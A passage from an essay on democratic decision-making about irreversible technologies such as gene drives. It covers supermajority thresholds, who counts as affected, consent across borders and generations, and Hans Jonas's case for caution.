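| 0.5 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 11 |

The right threshold therefore depends on how much people care about the future and how quickly opinion changes, so nobody could write a specific figure into a constitution with much confidence. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year. If the share of winners changes completely every year, δ is 0.99 and the threshold is 91%. If that change takes a decade, δ is about 0.9 and the threshold is 76%.

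### Too low or too high

In this special case, a wrong threshold does not do much harm unless it is extreme. When δ is 0.9, a simple majority achieves 79% of the best rule's gain over leaving blindly at the start. A 90% threshold achieves 82%, and one close to unanimity achieves almost none of it.

Moldovanu and Rosar find much larger losses where it would be best never to leave. In one of their example distributions, 43% of people would gain from leaving on average, and a majority would gain in about 40% of periods. If δ is 0.99, staying forever is worth about 7 units more in the future than leaving now, where one unit is the difference between the best and worst result for one person in one period. People who would gain from leaving today would gain only half a unit today, so they will vote to stay if they expect everyone else to keep doing so. But if they expect others to vote on their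 present interests, they also expect leaving to win soon. Staying would then only delay leaving, and the delay is worth about 0.38 units, less than the half unit they would gain today, so they vote to leave.

Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and the pessimistic one leaves society almost 7 units per person worse off. A 61% threshold for leaving prevents this because leaving is then less likely to win early. That raises the value of staying to more than half a unit, so everyone votes to stay.

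The loss from simple majority in such cases grows without limit as people give more weight to the future. The loss from too high a threshold stays below one unit when people give the future great weight, even where most people would gain from leaving on average. In the model, people who would lose today start voting to leave when they see that a high threshold might otherwise delay leaving for a very long time. Real opponents of a technology may never do this, especially if they think the technology is wrong. The conclusion that too low a threshold is the more dangerous mistake is therefore more convincing for very large and lasting possible harms than as a general rule.

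### The case for a simple majority

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Supermajority rules do not treat both options alike, because they favour the status quo. This is a fault only if the options deserve equal treatment, and May's theorem does not show that they do when voters can reconsider only one of them.

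Moldovanu and Rosar acknowledge a more practical objection, that a supermajority rule lets a minority impose the status quo. Under a two-thirds rule, 34% of voters could block a malaria-control project indefinitely. Zippelius recalls the extreme case of the *liberum veto*, which let a single member of the old Polish parliament block a decision and did great damage to the state.

The case for a supermajority also assumes that voters can still approve a rejected project later. If rejection is also final, there is effectively only one vote, and simple majority is the best rule for that case in Messner and Polborn's model.

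Unequal stakes can shift the threshold in either direction. If each loser loses three times as much as each winner gains, a project does more good than harm only when over 75% of people gain, even if it is reversible. If each winner gains three times as much as each loser loses, anything over 25% is enough. Families who lose children to malaria could therefore argue for a threshold below one half. A parliament is unlikely to accept that, but the same reasoning supports raising the threshold for a technology that could ruin a few people's lives.

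The models also assume that all voters know whether they would gain today and how likely they are to gain later. In a referendum on an unfamiliar technology, many voters may know neither. A two-thirds rule stops a release that 60% of voters mistakenly favour, but not one that 75% mistakenly favour. A simple majority is also not always too quick to approve an irreversible change. In an extension of Moldovanu and Rosar's model in which only 20% of people have extreme gains or losses and most of the rest are near the middle, the typical voter is more reluctant to make the change than the average gain justifies, so a simple majority is the best rule available.

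If irreversible decisions have a special threshold, someone has to decide which decisions are irreversible. If a simple majority of parliament can classify a project as reversible, it can avoid the supermajority rule whenever it wants to. Similarly, Messner and Polborn leave out rules that depend on a project's quality because people would argue over which rule applied.

### Repeating the vote

An irreversible option becomes permanent after winning a single vote, so repeated votes make its adoption more likely. In the example where a majority would gain from it in 40% of periods, the status quo has only an 8% chance of surviving five votes if people vote on their present interests. Requiring a larger majority raises that chance, but persistent supporters can still wait for a favourable moment.

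Moldovanu and Rosar therefore consider a vote in which either side needs a set supermajority to win. With a 60% requirement, 60% in favour would approve the project permanently, 60% against would reject it permanently, and any result in between would lead to another vote. They illustrate this with a remark by the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage, who said before the referendum that a 52–48 defeat would leave the matter unfinished but a defeat by two thirds to one third would end it.

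Under the ordinary rule, a vote to stay may only postpone the day when leaving wins. If a clear refusal can be permanent, staying may also lead to a lasting settlement, so even people who would gain from leaving today have more reason to vote to stay. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that if leaving is harmful on average and people give the future enough weight, leaving never wins, whatever margin is required. In the example with δ at 0.99, there is then no need to find the right threshold. Where leaving is sometimes the best choice, the margin does matter, and the best margin is the same as under the ordinary rule.

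Messner and Polborn suggest requiring a larger majority when voters reconsider a project they rejected. In their model, the best combination is close to a simple majority at the first vote and at least 63.6% at the second. People then have less reason to wait for a second vote, and the option to wait no longer makes society worse off. But developers could evade the higher requirement by changing a rejected project slightly and presenting it as new.

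A permanent refusal is also hard to guarantee. A parliament can ban a gene drive after a clear vote against it, but a later parliament can lift the ban. If voters expect that, the refusal is only another postponement, and those who would gain from release today have the same reason as before to vote for it. A refusal that did bind later parliaments would give up the option value of waiting, because people could not change their minds if the technology became safer.

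## Who is affected, and must they consent?

When a technology crosses borders, who may vote on it can matter more than how many votes it needs. Imagine a country of 10 million people where a disease carried by insects kills 20,000 a year. Its scientists have altered the insect in a way that would halve those deaths. The altered insects would spread into ten neighbouring countries that don't have the disease, each also with 10 million people. There they would have a 1% chance of doing serious damage to crops and wild plants, and nobody could recall them. The release would probably pass easily in a referendum held only in the first country, but if all eleven countries took part and everyone voted for their own interests, it would lose by ten to one.

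### A vote for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Its best-known modern version comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom to include in a democracy. Dahl also saw how far it might extend. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

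Goodin accepts that conclusion. Who a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can limit the electorate in advance to the people the outcome will affect. He therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. For almost any decision, that means almost everyone in the world, so he concludes that ideally everyone would vote on everything. He does not offer this as a practical reform, because existing states would resist it, voters speak different languages, and people's concern for strangers is limited.

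Goodin answers the objection that it is absurd to let billions of people with no stake in a decision vote on it. He argues that if people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and not change the result. If 8 billion outsiders voted at random on the insect release, their votes would typically shift the margin by about 90,000, far too little to overturn a margin of 90 million among the people affected. But if the outsiders leaned 51 to 49 in favour, perhaps out of sympathy for the sick, their margin would be 160 million and they would decide the result. Goodin concedes that non-random votes are a cause for concern. People with nothing to gain or lose from a controversial technology often still have strong opinions about it.

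People can have a say in a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray also mention the right to speak before a council, and rules that require decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. Having a say does not amount to consent, since people can still be outvoted.

### People whom the rules bind

Under the rival all-subjected principle, only people bound by a decision's rules get a say. Fung and Gray trace its reasoning to John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Governments command people and punish those who disobey, so they owe those people a justification. Many things affect people without commanding them. For example, a foreign company's cheaper product may ruin a shopkeeper, but few would say the shopkeeper should have had a vote on whether to make it.

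The principle works less well when harm crosses borders. In a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), Goodin and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius point out that a pollution law binds people who might pollute a river, but not people who drink from it. Read strictly, the principle would let only the polluters vote. Similarly, a permit to release insects binds the laboratory but requires nothing of the neighbours, who would therefore have no say.

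The all-subjected principle does not reliably keep electorates small, either. If Sweden made it a crime to run a betting website anywhere in the world, the law would purport to bind everyone, and everyone could claim a vote on it. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) suggests treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.

Defenders of the all-subjected principle can reply that the neighbours may have a right to protection from harm, through a treaty or a court, without having a right to vote. This is a good answer for harm that a court can stop or repair. For insects that nobody can recall, the protection has to come before the release, from a court with power over the country planning it.

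### Technologies that nobody can escape

Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that territorial electorates make sense only as an approximation of the people affected by their decisions. People once dealt mostly with others who lived nearby, so a territorial electorate included most of those affected. Goodin thinks globalization has weakened this match, and a technology that acts on the whole planet removes it.

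Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if the United States were well governed and its voters supported the project, people in the countries it harmed would have no democratic way to object. In the novel, foreign governments respond by sending spies and soldiers.

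Under the all-affected principle, a decision about a technology that reaches everyone, with no way to opt out, needs only one electorate. One common objection to the principle is therefore weak in such cases. Dahl worried that every decision might need a different electorate, because the people affected by a city's schools are not always those affected by its building rules.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, rejects the argument that democracy should be global because decisions affect people across borders. He argues that countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens need a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty in order to treat each other justly. This argument is strong against a world parliament but weaker against a joint decision on a single technology, which would leave states free to govern themselves in everything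 else.

The practical obstacles are harder to answer. Buchanan and Keohane observe that there is no global public, meaning a worldwide community that regularly discusses its common affairs and agrees on which to decide together. One proposed substitute is a worldwide body chosen by lottery. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim a "Right to AI" for every person and community that AI systems affect, and propose local AI councils and public audits. Such councils could influence how a city uses AI, but they could not stop a company on another continent from building a dangerous system.

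### When anyone can refuse

If people are owed more than a vote, they might be owed the power to refuse. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes, a single patient can veto some treatments even against the will of many experts. But other patients can still accept a treatment that one patient refuses, whereas one person who refused the insect release would stop it for everyone. Even if only one person in ten million would refuse, the eleven countries would have 11 such people on average, and the chance that nobody would refuse would be about 1 in 60,000. Each year without the release would mean 10,000 more deaths.

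Everyday activities raise the same problem as new technologies. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If everyone put at risk had to consent, the result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates", in which any resident could forbid the rest of the town to drive, and the others could forbid that resident to heat a house with coal.

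*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep a right against risk without forbidding almost all action. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's right. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. But imposing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death on each of 100 million people would be expected to kill 1,000 of them. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected more fundamentally that a tradition which counts stealing a pin as a violation of rights has no principled way to say which risks are too small to matter.

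The other way is to give up the claim that rights are absolute. That requires deciding when the right not to be put at risk can be overridden, and philosophers disagree on this.

### What people would agree to

One answer is to ask what people would accept under fair conditions. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. In the invented case, such a person would have a 1 in 11 chance of living in the country with the disease. Suppose the release would benefit each resident of that country by 10 units on average, and ecological damage would harm each neighbour by 10 units. With a 1% chance of damage, each neighbour's expected loss is 0.1 units.

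Harsanyi held that a rational person in this position would choose whatever gives the best average result. The release gains 0.82 per person on average, so that person would approve it. Rawls thought people would try to make the worst position as good as possible. Some people die of the disease with or without the release, so his rule gives no clear reason to approve it. If the damage could cause a famine worse than the disease, his rule would give a reason to refuse. However, Rawls meant his argument to apply to the basic institutions of a society, not to single projects.

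Hansson concludes from the debate over Rawls that there is no single rule for handling risk that everybody in such a position would adopt. If they did all follow the same rule, he adds, the rule would determine the outcome and their agreement would add little. A government that relied on hypothetical consent would therefore be choosing its neighbours' attitude to disaster for them, when much of the disagreement between the countries is about that attitude.

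### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution, which does not rely on agreement, starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. He tries five rules for when that right can be overridden, each correcting a fault in the one before it.

| A person may be put at risk only if | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|
| **1.** Someone gains more than the risk costs | Allowed, since the total gain is 100 million units and the total expected loss is 10 million |
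| **2.** That same person gains more than the risk costs | Forbidden, since the neighbours gain nothing |
| **3.** Rule 2 holds, or several people bear the same risk in a system that benefits that person | Allowed if the neighbours may release similar insects and gain enough by it |
| **4.** The risk is part of a system of risk-taking that benefits that person | Allowed if each neighbour gains overall from the risks that the countries run for one another |
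| **5.** Rule 4 holds and the system is equitable | Allowed if each neighbour also gets a fair share of the gains |

The first rule lets a society sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, and the second would forbid nearly all road traffic. The third permits driving, because drivers put each other at the same risk, but it does not let people exchange one kind of risk for another. The fourth allows such exchanges, so someone may live near a factory that makes products for other people, while those people live near a factory that makes products for that person. Hansson adds fairness in the fifth rule because the fourth would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.

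Under the fifth rule, the country with the disease could not justify the release merely by counting the lives it would save. It would also have to offer its neighbours something, such as helping them against floods or accepting the risks from their dams. This meets the neighbours' main complaint, and nobody can block the release without good reason. The test is still demanding, because a farmer whose crops are unusually vulnerable might lose overall even if the farmer's country gains.

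Exchange also works best with many small risks, because their burdens even out over time. The burden of permanently losing a staple crop might never even out. Somebody also has to judge whether the exchange is fair. If the first country designed a fair package and released the insects without asking its neighbours, it would have treated them justly in one respect, but without authorization from anyone entitled to speak for them.

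### A say in proportion to the stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey would keep the vote but give more power to people with more at stake. They argue that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people who hardly care can overrule those who care a great deal. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends a version of this view with an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal, so everyone loses on the decision that matters most to them, but all three pass if votes are weighted by stakes.

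Weighting also reverses the result in the invented case. The country with the disease has 100 million of the 110 million units at stake, so it would hold 91% of the voting power instead of 9%. However, this depends on the estimate that the ecological risk is 1%. At 10%, the two sides would have equal power, and above that the neighbours would win. Whoever estimates the risk therefore determines how voting power is divided, and when a technology is unfamiliar, people are often arguing about the size of that risk.

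If everyone votes in their own interest, a vote weighted this way gives the same answer as adding up gains and losses. It therefore has the same fault as Hansson's first rule, since a large enough benefit to some people can justify any risk to others.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose an alternative in which nobody has to measure other people's stakes. Everyone gets the same amount of voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. If residents of the first country used half of theirs on the release and the neighbours used 1%, the release would win by 5 million votes to 1 million. But people who face several dangers at once would have less voting power to use on each.

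Weighted votes could also favour the rich, who have property and investments in many places. Angell and Huseby reply that the weights should reflect how much a decision affects people's control over their own lives, not how much money they have at stake. They think such control matters more to people who have little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

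### States and communities as stand-ins

Consent becomes more practical if governments give it on behalf of their people. In the invented case, this would leave ten foreign vetoes instead of 100 million. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, defends a qualified requirement that states consent to international agreements. He considers states the most effective way yet developed to make power accountable to people, and a state that can refuse can also bargain over the terms.

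On Christiano's view, a refusal does not count if it is irrational, self-defeating or an attempt to benefit from other states' efforts without contributing. If a neighbour refused because its government denied that insects carry the disease, when nearly all informed scientists agree that they do, it could not block the release. A neighbour with reasonable worries about its crops could block it, but would have to propose a feasible alternative, such as a vaccination programme. Christiano also wants negotiations to be fair, ideally with each state's bargaining power in proportion to its population and major stakes rather than its wealth.

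His proposal concerns agreements on shared aims, such as reducing severe poverty. A state that refuses one can often stay out while others go ahead. The neighbours cannot stay out of the insects' range, so a single valid refusal would stop the release for everyone. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%.

Smaller communities could hold the veto instead, as indigenous peoples seek to do under the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Community leaders may know better what residents want, but unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of vetoes grows. If the neighbours had 1,000 districts, each independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that all would agree is about 1 in 23,000. Larger units hide more disagreement, since all ten states could consent with 49% of the voters in each opposed.

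An undemocratic state's consent may not show what its people want. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that lacks legitimacy cannot make anything else legitimate by consenting to it. They also object to requiring every state's consent, because this would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. Suppose that three of the ten neighbours are dictatorships. If their rulers' consent counts, 30 million people may face the risk because three rulers accepted a payment. If it does not count, those people have no say unless something replaces it.

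A democratic government's consent is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democracy may be unable to risk refusing, and that many layers of delegation separate voters from the officials who act for them. They argue that, to be legitimate, a global institution normally needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but that this consent is not enough. They also warn that these states tend to be richer and answer to their own citizens, so relying on them alone may harm the world's poorest people.

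There is a case for treating a dictatorship's consent and refusal differently because only a refusal can be reconsidered, even though 10,000 people in the country with the disease would die for each year of refusal. A ruler's consent could count for little without independent evidence of what the population wants, and a refusal could lead to an inquiry into whether the population has good reason to object.

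## May people alive today bind later generations?

A government cannot ask future generations to accept a risk, as it can ask its neighbours, who can refuse. Yet an irreversible release of a technology may affect many more people in those generations than are alive today. Thomas Jefferson took up the problem in 1789, when one generation mostly imposed debts and constitutions on the next.

### Jefferson and Madison

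In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and take its produce without damaging it or using it up. Jefferson concluded that the dead have no authority over the earth. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, the people who had passed a law would no longer be a majority. He therefore argued that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years unless the living passed it again.

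Jefferson argued that the power to repeal old laws is not enough to free the living from them, because repeal takes organization, and unequal representation, factions and bribery get in the way. If laws expired automatically, supporters would have to organize to renew them, and opponents would no longer have to organize to repeal them.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a constitution lapsing on a fixed date might leave the country without a government, and that if property laws lapsed too, property would lose value as the date approached. He also thought that some debts rightly pass to the next generation. A loan that pays for defeating an invader benefits people born after the war, so they can fairly help repay it. He argued that people who leave ordinary laws standing have tacitly accepted them.

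Madison's argument about laws was stronger than Jefferson's, and Jefferson's limit would have changed less than it seems. *Sovereignty across living generations*, by the philosopher Axel Gosseries (2025), notes that written constitutions last less than 20 years on average. But tacit acceptance makes sense only for things that people could have rejected. Voters may have accepted an old tax that they leave in place, but they may have no way to remove modified mosquitoes. Madison's point about debt applies better to irreversible technology. People born after the end of malaria would benefit from it all their lives, which counts in favour of some irreversible projects.

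### Inherited laws and inherited facts

In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (2021), Gosseries also asks whether the living can rule later people at all, defining ruling as laying down a rule and enforcing it. A state can do this even to someone abroad, by arresting them when they come home or seizing a house they left behind, but nothing similar works across time. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that orders a special commemoration of the Armenian genocide in 2115. If Armenians abolish the duty in 2114, nobody from 2021 can come back to punish them. The political scientist Ludvig Beckman made the same point in 2013, arguing that no law applies to future people unless they affirm it themselves.

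Old rules can still be hard to abandon. A country that wants to repudiate foreign debt taken on by an earlier generation will face living creditors. Gosseries treats this as pressure from other living people who choose to uphold the old contract, so it does not show that the dead rule anyone.

A physical change to the world can constrain later generations without anyone enforcing it. Gosseries points out that destroying an island keeps people off it far more surely than a law against landing there. People can also leave their successors without the means to break a rule, which he calls enforcement through deprivation. His examples are opposition to research on some forms of AI and geoengineering. A ban on such research binds later people less tightly than destroying an island does, since they can usually do the research themselves.

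### Do the living govern the unborn?

The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people a rule binds. If the living cannot rule the future, no present rule binds future people, so the principle gives them no claim to a say, however badly a decision affects them. In 2021 Gosseries accepted that the living cannot rule the future, but he considered the exclusion of future people an objection to the principle. He asked why a government would need democratic legitimacy to fix the colour of future ice creams, but not to decide whether humankind survives.

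In *What is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023), Gosseries holds that present decisions govern future people. Beckman's *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025) disputes this and a second claim in Gosseries's book.

| Premise | Gosseries, 2023 | Beckman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Those who govern people owe them democratic legitimacy | Yes | Yes |
| Present decisions govern future people | Yes | No, because imposing burdens on people is not the same as governing them |
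| Decisions are legitimate only if the people governed authorize them | Yes | Not always |
| Future people cannot authorize present decisions | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | No policy can be legitimate toward future people | The living owe them no such legitimacy, and if they did, they might be able to provide it |

Beckman judges whether one group governs another by whether it has de facto authority over them, and he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have it over another. *Legitimate Authority and the Business Corporation* offers one definition, on which someone has de facto authority if they intend others to follow their directives and those others generally do. On that definition, a ministry that releases a gene drive today does not govern the people of 2126, since it gives them no directives. That seems a correct use of the word "govern", but it does little to settle whether people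 alive today may bind later generations. People have wanted a say over their rulers partly to protect themselves from harm, and a ministry can do later generations lasting harm without giving them any orders.

Beckman's argument about authorization is stronger. He argues that someone can sometimes legitimately speak for people who never appointed them. Outside politics, guardians do this for small children. But a child can grow up and take a bad guardian to court. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that future people can neither appoint their representatives nor hold them to account. They therefore cannot correct a representative who misjudges their interests.

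In *Axel Gosseries*, a review of Gosseries's book, Weinbrenner (2024) reports that Gosseries calls policies affecting people who cannot take part "a-legitimate", a milder word than "illegitimate". According to the review, Gosseries says that the living can do no better than be "benevolent dictators" toward the future, and that nobody should cite legitimacy toward the future as a reason for a policy. Neither side in a dispute about a release can therefore claim a mandate from future children, whether the developer points to those the project would save or opponents point to those who would inherit a damaged ecosystem.

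The living still owe each other a democratic decision, including on matters that mainly concern the future, and they may also owe future people justice. But the idea of owing them justice faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who is born by changing who meets whom and when people have children. Suppose a country uses up its resources and its people are poor in 2200. Under a thriftier policy, different people would have been born. Gosseries (2024), in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, asks how a policy can have made people worse off if they would not have existed without it.

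His preferred answer is that people can wrong others without harming them, by leaving them less than a fair share. Gheaus and Meijers reply in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025) that duties between generations whose lives overlap can account for more of what we owe later generations than he allows. Children already born will exist whatever the government decides next year, so its decision can harm them in the ordinary sense. The non-identity problem also has less force against a complaint about legitimacy, because people can object that a ruler had no right to decide for them without having to show that they would have been better off under another.

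### Protecting the power to decide

Nobody knows what people will want in 200 years, but they will presumably need some way to decide things together. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson builds on this to argue that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, rather than of posterity's welfare in general. The less demanding version of his principle requires them to leave later citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have themselves. The more demanding version requires them to give later citizens as much control as possible without losing control of their own decisions. Both versions avoid the non-identity problem because they protect a process rather than particular people.

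The principle is stricter about some technologies than others. A gene drive that wiped out one species of mosquito would remove an option from later parliaments but leave their powers intact, so a trustee might well allow it. A superintelligence that nobody could control would violate even the weaker version, since later citizens might have no real decisions left to make. The leniency is also a weakness, because a country could lose its fertile soil while keeping excellent elections, and Thompson's trustees have little power to protect the soil. Their task is much narrower than the duty to future humanity that the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed.

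In *Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People*, the philosopher Matthias Fritsch argues from the democratic practice of taking turns. People hold office for a time and then hand it on, and he counts people not yet born among their successors. Many parliamentary countries have a similar convention for the few weeks around an election, when the government avoids major commitments that would bind its successor. This convention would be far too strict for a whole generation. A generation always has a successor, so it could never take an irreversible step, even to end a disease. The argument works better as a rule against leaving successors with nothing to govern.

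### A third of parliament

These duties are awkward to turn into institutions. Giving future people votes would not work, because they may vastly outnumber the living, and proxies casting one vote for each of them would then always win. *Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) mentions limiting what present voters can do instead, for instance with a veto.

Thompson suggests a body of trustees, either an expert commission or a citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lottery. The trustees could temporarily stop a government act that would seriously damage future democratic capacities, and an independent court would then review the challenge. They could also require governments to publish "posterity impact statements" justifying such damage. Thompson offers these as speculative examples. Because he would let the trustees challenge mainly changes to political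 procedure, they might have no power over a permit to release an insect.

The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli at first proposed separate legislators for the future, whom citizens would elect with a second vote. Thompson objected that any fixed number of such seats would be arbitrary, and that the state would have to decide which groups truly represent the future. Ekeli's later proposal avoids both problems by using ordinary legislators. It would let one third or more of them delay a bill's final passage until after the next election if they believe the bill could seriously harm posterity. A second device would let the same minority call a referendum on the bill.

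Under Ekeli's rule, 50 members of a 150-seat parliament could delay a bill that legalized a release until after the next election, when a simple majority could pass it. Under a two-thirds rule, 51 members could block it for good. The best answer to the charge that Ekeli's rule lets a minority govern is that the minority can only delay the bill, and voters elect the parliament that makes the final decision. If elections come every four years and bills arrive evenly, the average delay is two years.

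Members might also use the power to obstruct bills that have nothing to do with posterity. Denmark offers some evidence about this risk, because its 1953 constitution lets one third of members delay an expropriation bill until after an election and call a referendum on most other bills. In the next 70 years, members forced a referendum on ordinary laws only once, in 1963, when voters rejected all four land laws put to them. The threat of a referendum may have changed other bills before they reached a vote, but the power did not paralyse parliament.

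Other objections are harder to meet. The delay ends with an election in which only living people vote, and Thompson counts their preference for the near future among the causes of the problem. Waiting for an election gives them time to learn about the bill and a reason to discuss it, but no new reason to care about its distant effects. The rule can also delay laws that would help posterity. A third of members could delay an emissions-cutting bill by arguing that slower growth would hurt their grandchildren. Finally, the rule applies only to bills, so it would not cover a release that a regulator can approve under an existing law.

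### Germany's emissions and France's waste

Courts can protect later choices without waiting for a minority of legislators to act. In March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a climate law that set emission limits only up to 2030. The court used an estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, most of which the law would have allowed by 2030. In passages that Gosseries quotes, the court held that this narrowed the options left after 2030 so much that it endangered "practically every type of freedom". The constitution requires the state to protect the climate, so smaller cuts before 2030 would force Germany to impose harsher ones later.

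Because the complainants were alive and many were young, the court could protect their own later freedom without deciding whether unborn people have rights or who might speak for them. This is a legal form of the argument from overlapping generations. Both work for harm that arrives within a lifetime, but a court would have to stretch the reasoning to cover waste that leaks in 5,000 years. The judges left the size of the cuts largely to parliament and ordered it to set out a path beyond 2030. Within months parliament brought the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

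French law lets later generations reconsider decisions about the deep disposal of nuclear waste. A 2006 law requires any deep repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years, with the exact period set in its licence. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue with the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Operators must be able to retrieve the waste during the reversible period, officials must review the project at least every five years, and only parliament can authorize final closure.

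A century is about four generations, but the most dangerous waste stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. The law therefore guarantees a choice only to the first few generations, who will decide whether later ones get one. A later parliament could also repeal the requirement, but by then it might have working tunnels and decades of reviews to draw on, so it would at least be making its own decision if it chose to seal the waste early.

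### What a kept option costs

An open repository needs ventilation, pumps, guards and people who know how to retrieve the waste. If people alive today leave all this to later generations, they leave them the choice of retrieving the waste but also the cost of keeping that choice open. People alive today could instead pay in advance through a fund. Suppose upkeep costs 1 unit a year for 100 years. A fund that earns 2% a year above inflation would need about 43 units at the start. If it earned only 0.5%, the money would run out after about 49 years, and people who never agreed to the plan would have to pay for the upkeep or abandon the repository.

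Of the things needed to keep an option open for later generations, money is the easiest to provide. Gosseries (2023), in *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity*, discusses the worry that a language or a complex transport technology may disappear if nobody uses it. Keeping such things available may require some people to go on using them, which raises the question of who. A gene drive could create a similar burden. If scientists kept a wild population of unmodified mosquitoes so that later generations could restore the species, people in nearby villages would go on living with malaria to preserve a choice that later generations might never make. A laboratory colony would be fairer, though somebody would have to look after it for as long as the option lasted.

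Preserving a choice for later generations also imposes on them, but usually less than removing it would, because people can often give up an option they do not want. A later parliament that finds an open waste repository too expensive can seal it, but it may be unable to retrieve the waste from one that was already sealed. This holds only while later generations are organized enough to close the tunnels properly. If war or poverty drove the staff away, an open repository could be more dangerous than a sealed one, and the people living above it would bear that risk even though nobody could use the option any more.

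## Can danger justify deciding without the public?

Reversible repositories and delayed bills protect later generations only as long as living voters support them. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas doubted that voters would. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he raised the possibility that dangers from technology would become too serious for democracies to handle. Ferguson (2025) reports in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas recalled members of every party invoking him in the West German parliament.

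### Putting the bad forecast first

Jonas argued that until modern times, people could judge an action by its effects on those nearby. *Technology and Responsibility* quotes the chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that admires humans for netting fish and harnessing horses. Hunters and farmers could not damage nature as a whole, but modern industry can, and its effects reach further into the future than anyone can predict. Jonas worried more about gradual damage from growing production, consumption and population than about nuclear war, which he thought plain fear might prevent.

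His argument for caution has four steps:

1. The effects of modern technology extend beyond people's ability to foresee them.
2. Some possible effects would end humanity or destroy what makes a life human.
3. A person may gamble with their own life, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. No gain could make up for losing it, and future people cannot consent to the risk.
4. When forecasts differ and humanity is at stake, the bad forecast should therefore outweigh the good one, even if the bad outcome is merely possible.

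Jonas's position is stricter than ordinary precaution. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that precautionary measures are provisional and officials adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. The authority in Arrow and Fisher's example preserves a forest until it learns what the forest is worth, but an authority that followed Jonas would have no set time to reconsider.

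Jonas also thought that people learn what they value through fear, an idea he called the "heuristics of fear". People often cannot say what makes a life human until they picture losing it. He mentions Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Its readers may discover how much they care about freedom when they recoil from a society of contented, drugged citizens.

These four steps don't establish who should decide. If Jonas is right, nobody can authorize a gamble with humanity's existence, whether a unanimous public, a dictator or a panel of scientists. A democracy could enforce his rule through a constitutional court. To justify excluding the public, he also had to claim that democracies would break the rule.

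### Tyranny, sacrifice and concealment

Jonas did make that claim. He doubted that people in comfortable countries would give up their habits for the unborn, and he thought that elections and markets rewarded short-term thinking. He asked whether communist or capitalist states could better impose restraint. In theory, communist states had economies planned around need, governments with total power and a morality of self-denial. But according to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he found that they too pursued economic gain and worshipped technology.

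He contemplated government by a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He wanted people to consume less, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". *The Wisdom of Fear* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023) notes that he thought people who face lasting sacrifices must identify with their government, even a dictatorial one.

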